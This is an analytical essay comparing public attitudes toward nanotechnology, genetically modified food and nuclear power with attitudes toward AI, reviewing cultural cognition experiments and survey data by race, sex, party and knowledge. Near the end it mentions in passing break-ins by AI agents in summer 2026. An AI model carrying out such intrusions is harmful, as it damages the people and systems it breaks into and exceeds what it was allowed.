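Nanotechnology was a good test case because few people already had an opinion to defend. In December 2006, 53% of Americans had heard nothing about it and 28% had heard just a little. Among those who knew more, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Some researchers had inferred that everyone else would also come to favor nanotechnology as they learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls this the "familiarity hypothesis".

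*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes the full experiment. About 1,500 people read a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same definition, a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and a paragraph on possible dangers, such as harmful particles and invisible surveillance devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

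| Group | Definition only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Men | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| Women | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| White people | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black people | 2.32 | 2.02 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The same information about nanotechnology moved people with opposite values in opposite directions, leaving the average view unchanged, so familiarity doesn't seem to make people favourable. People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which their knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. They were more likely to be male, white, well educated and individualist. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) quotes Kahan's explanation that people who are enthusiastic about technology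 learn about new kinds of it before others do.

But the effect is small. On a scale that spans three points, the two opposing groups were 0.08 apart before the information and 0.24 apart in the other direction after it. The change was significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The split between hierarchists and egalitarians alone was not significant at the 5% level even on the one-sided test.

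With or without information, men and women differed more in their views of nanotechnology than the two cultural groups did, and so did white and Black people. The last figure for Black respondents may come from only about 40 people. The experiment shows that values affect how people take in new information, but a person's sex was a better guide to their view of nanotechnology than their values were.

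### Genetically modified food

American farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) crops quickly from the mid-1990s, while the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Americans are not enthusiastic about GM food, though. In a December 2017 survey of 501 American adults, reported in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019), 91% expressed at least some opposition, meaning they chose 2 or more on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 4.5, slightly on the opposed side of the midpoint.

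Liberals, moderates and conservatives did not differ significantly. But when the same survey asked another 499 people about climate change, liberals averaged 1.9 and conservatives 4.2 on a seven-point scale of disagreement with the scientific consensus. So a technology can worry most of the country for two decades without becoming a partisan issue.

Earlier worries about genetic engineering varied by race and sex. In the 1992–93 survey, white men saw less risk in genetically engineered bacteria than white women did, and non-white men saw significantly more risk than white women did.

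Fernbach and his colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding of GM food, then gave them 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored on the quiz and the higher they rated their own understanding. Among the most extreme opponents, those who knew least also tended to think they knew most. A separate survey found the same pattern for gene therapy, although people opposed it less.

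The paper's title overstates the finding. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.2 between opposition and quiz scores, so one explains only about 4% of the variance in the other. Many strong opponents must have scored well. The quiz also tested school science, which has little to do with some objections to GM crops, such as the power they give to seed companies. Claire Robinson, who writes for the campaign group GMWatch, challenged the study's evidence in *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019).

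A follow-up survey partly addresses this objection. When the researchers asked opponents for their main reason, 73% named food safety or health, and the pattern held within that group. It also held after controls for education.

The link between opposition and knowing less seems to be common in Europe too. A 2005 European Union survey found significantly lower knowledge scores among stronger opponents in 20 of 25 countries, including France and Germany. A much smaller survey in 2016 covered about 500 people each in the United States, France and Germany. Opponents in all three countries thought they knew more than other people did, but they clearly knew less only in the United States. The link can't explain why European governments were stricter, since it was no stronger in Europe.

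### What critics of cultural cognition reply

The main objection to cultural cognition is that it understates the role of knowledge. In Fernbach's data, people who knew less tended to oppose GM food more, whatever their politics. On climate change, the same pattern held for liberals and moderates but not for conservatives. Fernbach and colleagues conclude that knowledge and ideology both matter, and that their relative importance depends on the issue. They cite a 2017 comment by the psychologist Sander van der Linden and others, whose title describes the choice between culture and cognition as "a false dilemma".

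A second problem is that the split in the laboratory did not appear outside it. Fernbach and colleagues describe an analysis of the General Social Survey in which opinion divided along political lines on a range of scientific disputes, including evolution and climate change, but not on GM food or nanotechnology, the only two exceptions. Kahan and colleagues had warned that nanotechnology could become divisive, as nuclear power had, though they said this was not inevitable, and a decade later it had not happened.

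*Nuclear Cognition* offers a possible explanation that gives leaders a larger role. De Kirby and Nordhaus accept that egalitarians came to oppose nuclear power and hierarchists and individualists to support it, but they argue that the split began among politicians, activists and experts in the 1960s and that the public followed. The divide was widest among educated and politically engaged people, who hear most from leaders. On this account, values make people ready to take sides, but they take them only after leaders they trust have done so. Nobody prominent campaigned on nanotechnology, so people had no leader to follow.

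### How far the comparison with AI goes

The gap between women and men is the only pattern that recurred each time. It also appears with AI, but is much smaller. Income is the next most consistent pattern. The men who saw little risk in 1992–93 were richer than average, people with high incomes are less opposed to a nuclear plant nearby, and the richest Americans are the least likely to expect harm from AI.

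Opposition has not followed the same age or party lines from one technology to the next. Older people are more opposed than younger people to a nuclear plant nearby, while concern about AI has grown fastest among people under 30. Democrats are more opposed than Republicans to nuclear power, but opinion on GM food did not divide by party. Republicans were once more worried than Democrats about AI, and now Democrats are more worried. The earlier Republican worry is hard to explain with cultural cognition theory, which predicts that conservatives, who tend to be more hierarchical and individualist, will play down the dangers of a commercial technology.

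Opinion has since moved towards the prediction. Flanders and Nungsari cite earlier research in which individualism and egalitarianism shaped people's attitudes to AI. But the value profiles in their own study barely predicted people's opinions of AI, so values are a weak guide to what an individual thinks of it.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel for data centres, since both are large local projects that residents can fight, but it is a poor parallel for AI as a whole. Few people deal with a reactor, so they judge nuclear power largely from the news and what leaders say, whereas most young adults use chatbots themselves. Opponents can also block a reactor at a planning meeting, but they cannot stop software that way. Nuclear accidents changed public opinion within weeks, while the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 barely changed how Americans expected AI to affect their daily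 lives.

GM food shows that broad worry can last without a political party behind it, but shoppers can often avoid GM food by reading labels, while workers can't opt out when their employer adopts AI. The link between knowledge and attitudes also seems to differ. People who say they know a lot about either technology are more worried about it. But people who did well on factual questions about GM food were less opposed to it, while those who did well on factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulation.

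Of the earlier technologies, nanotechnology is the least like AI. Kahan's experiment could change people's views because eight in ten knew little or nothing about the subject. A balanced pair of paragraphs would probably change fewer minds about AI, because most people already have a view of it.
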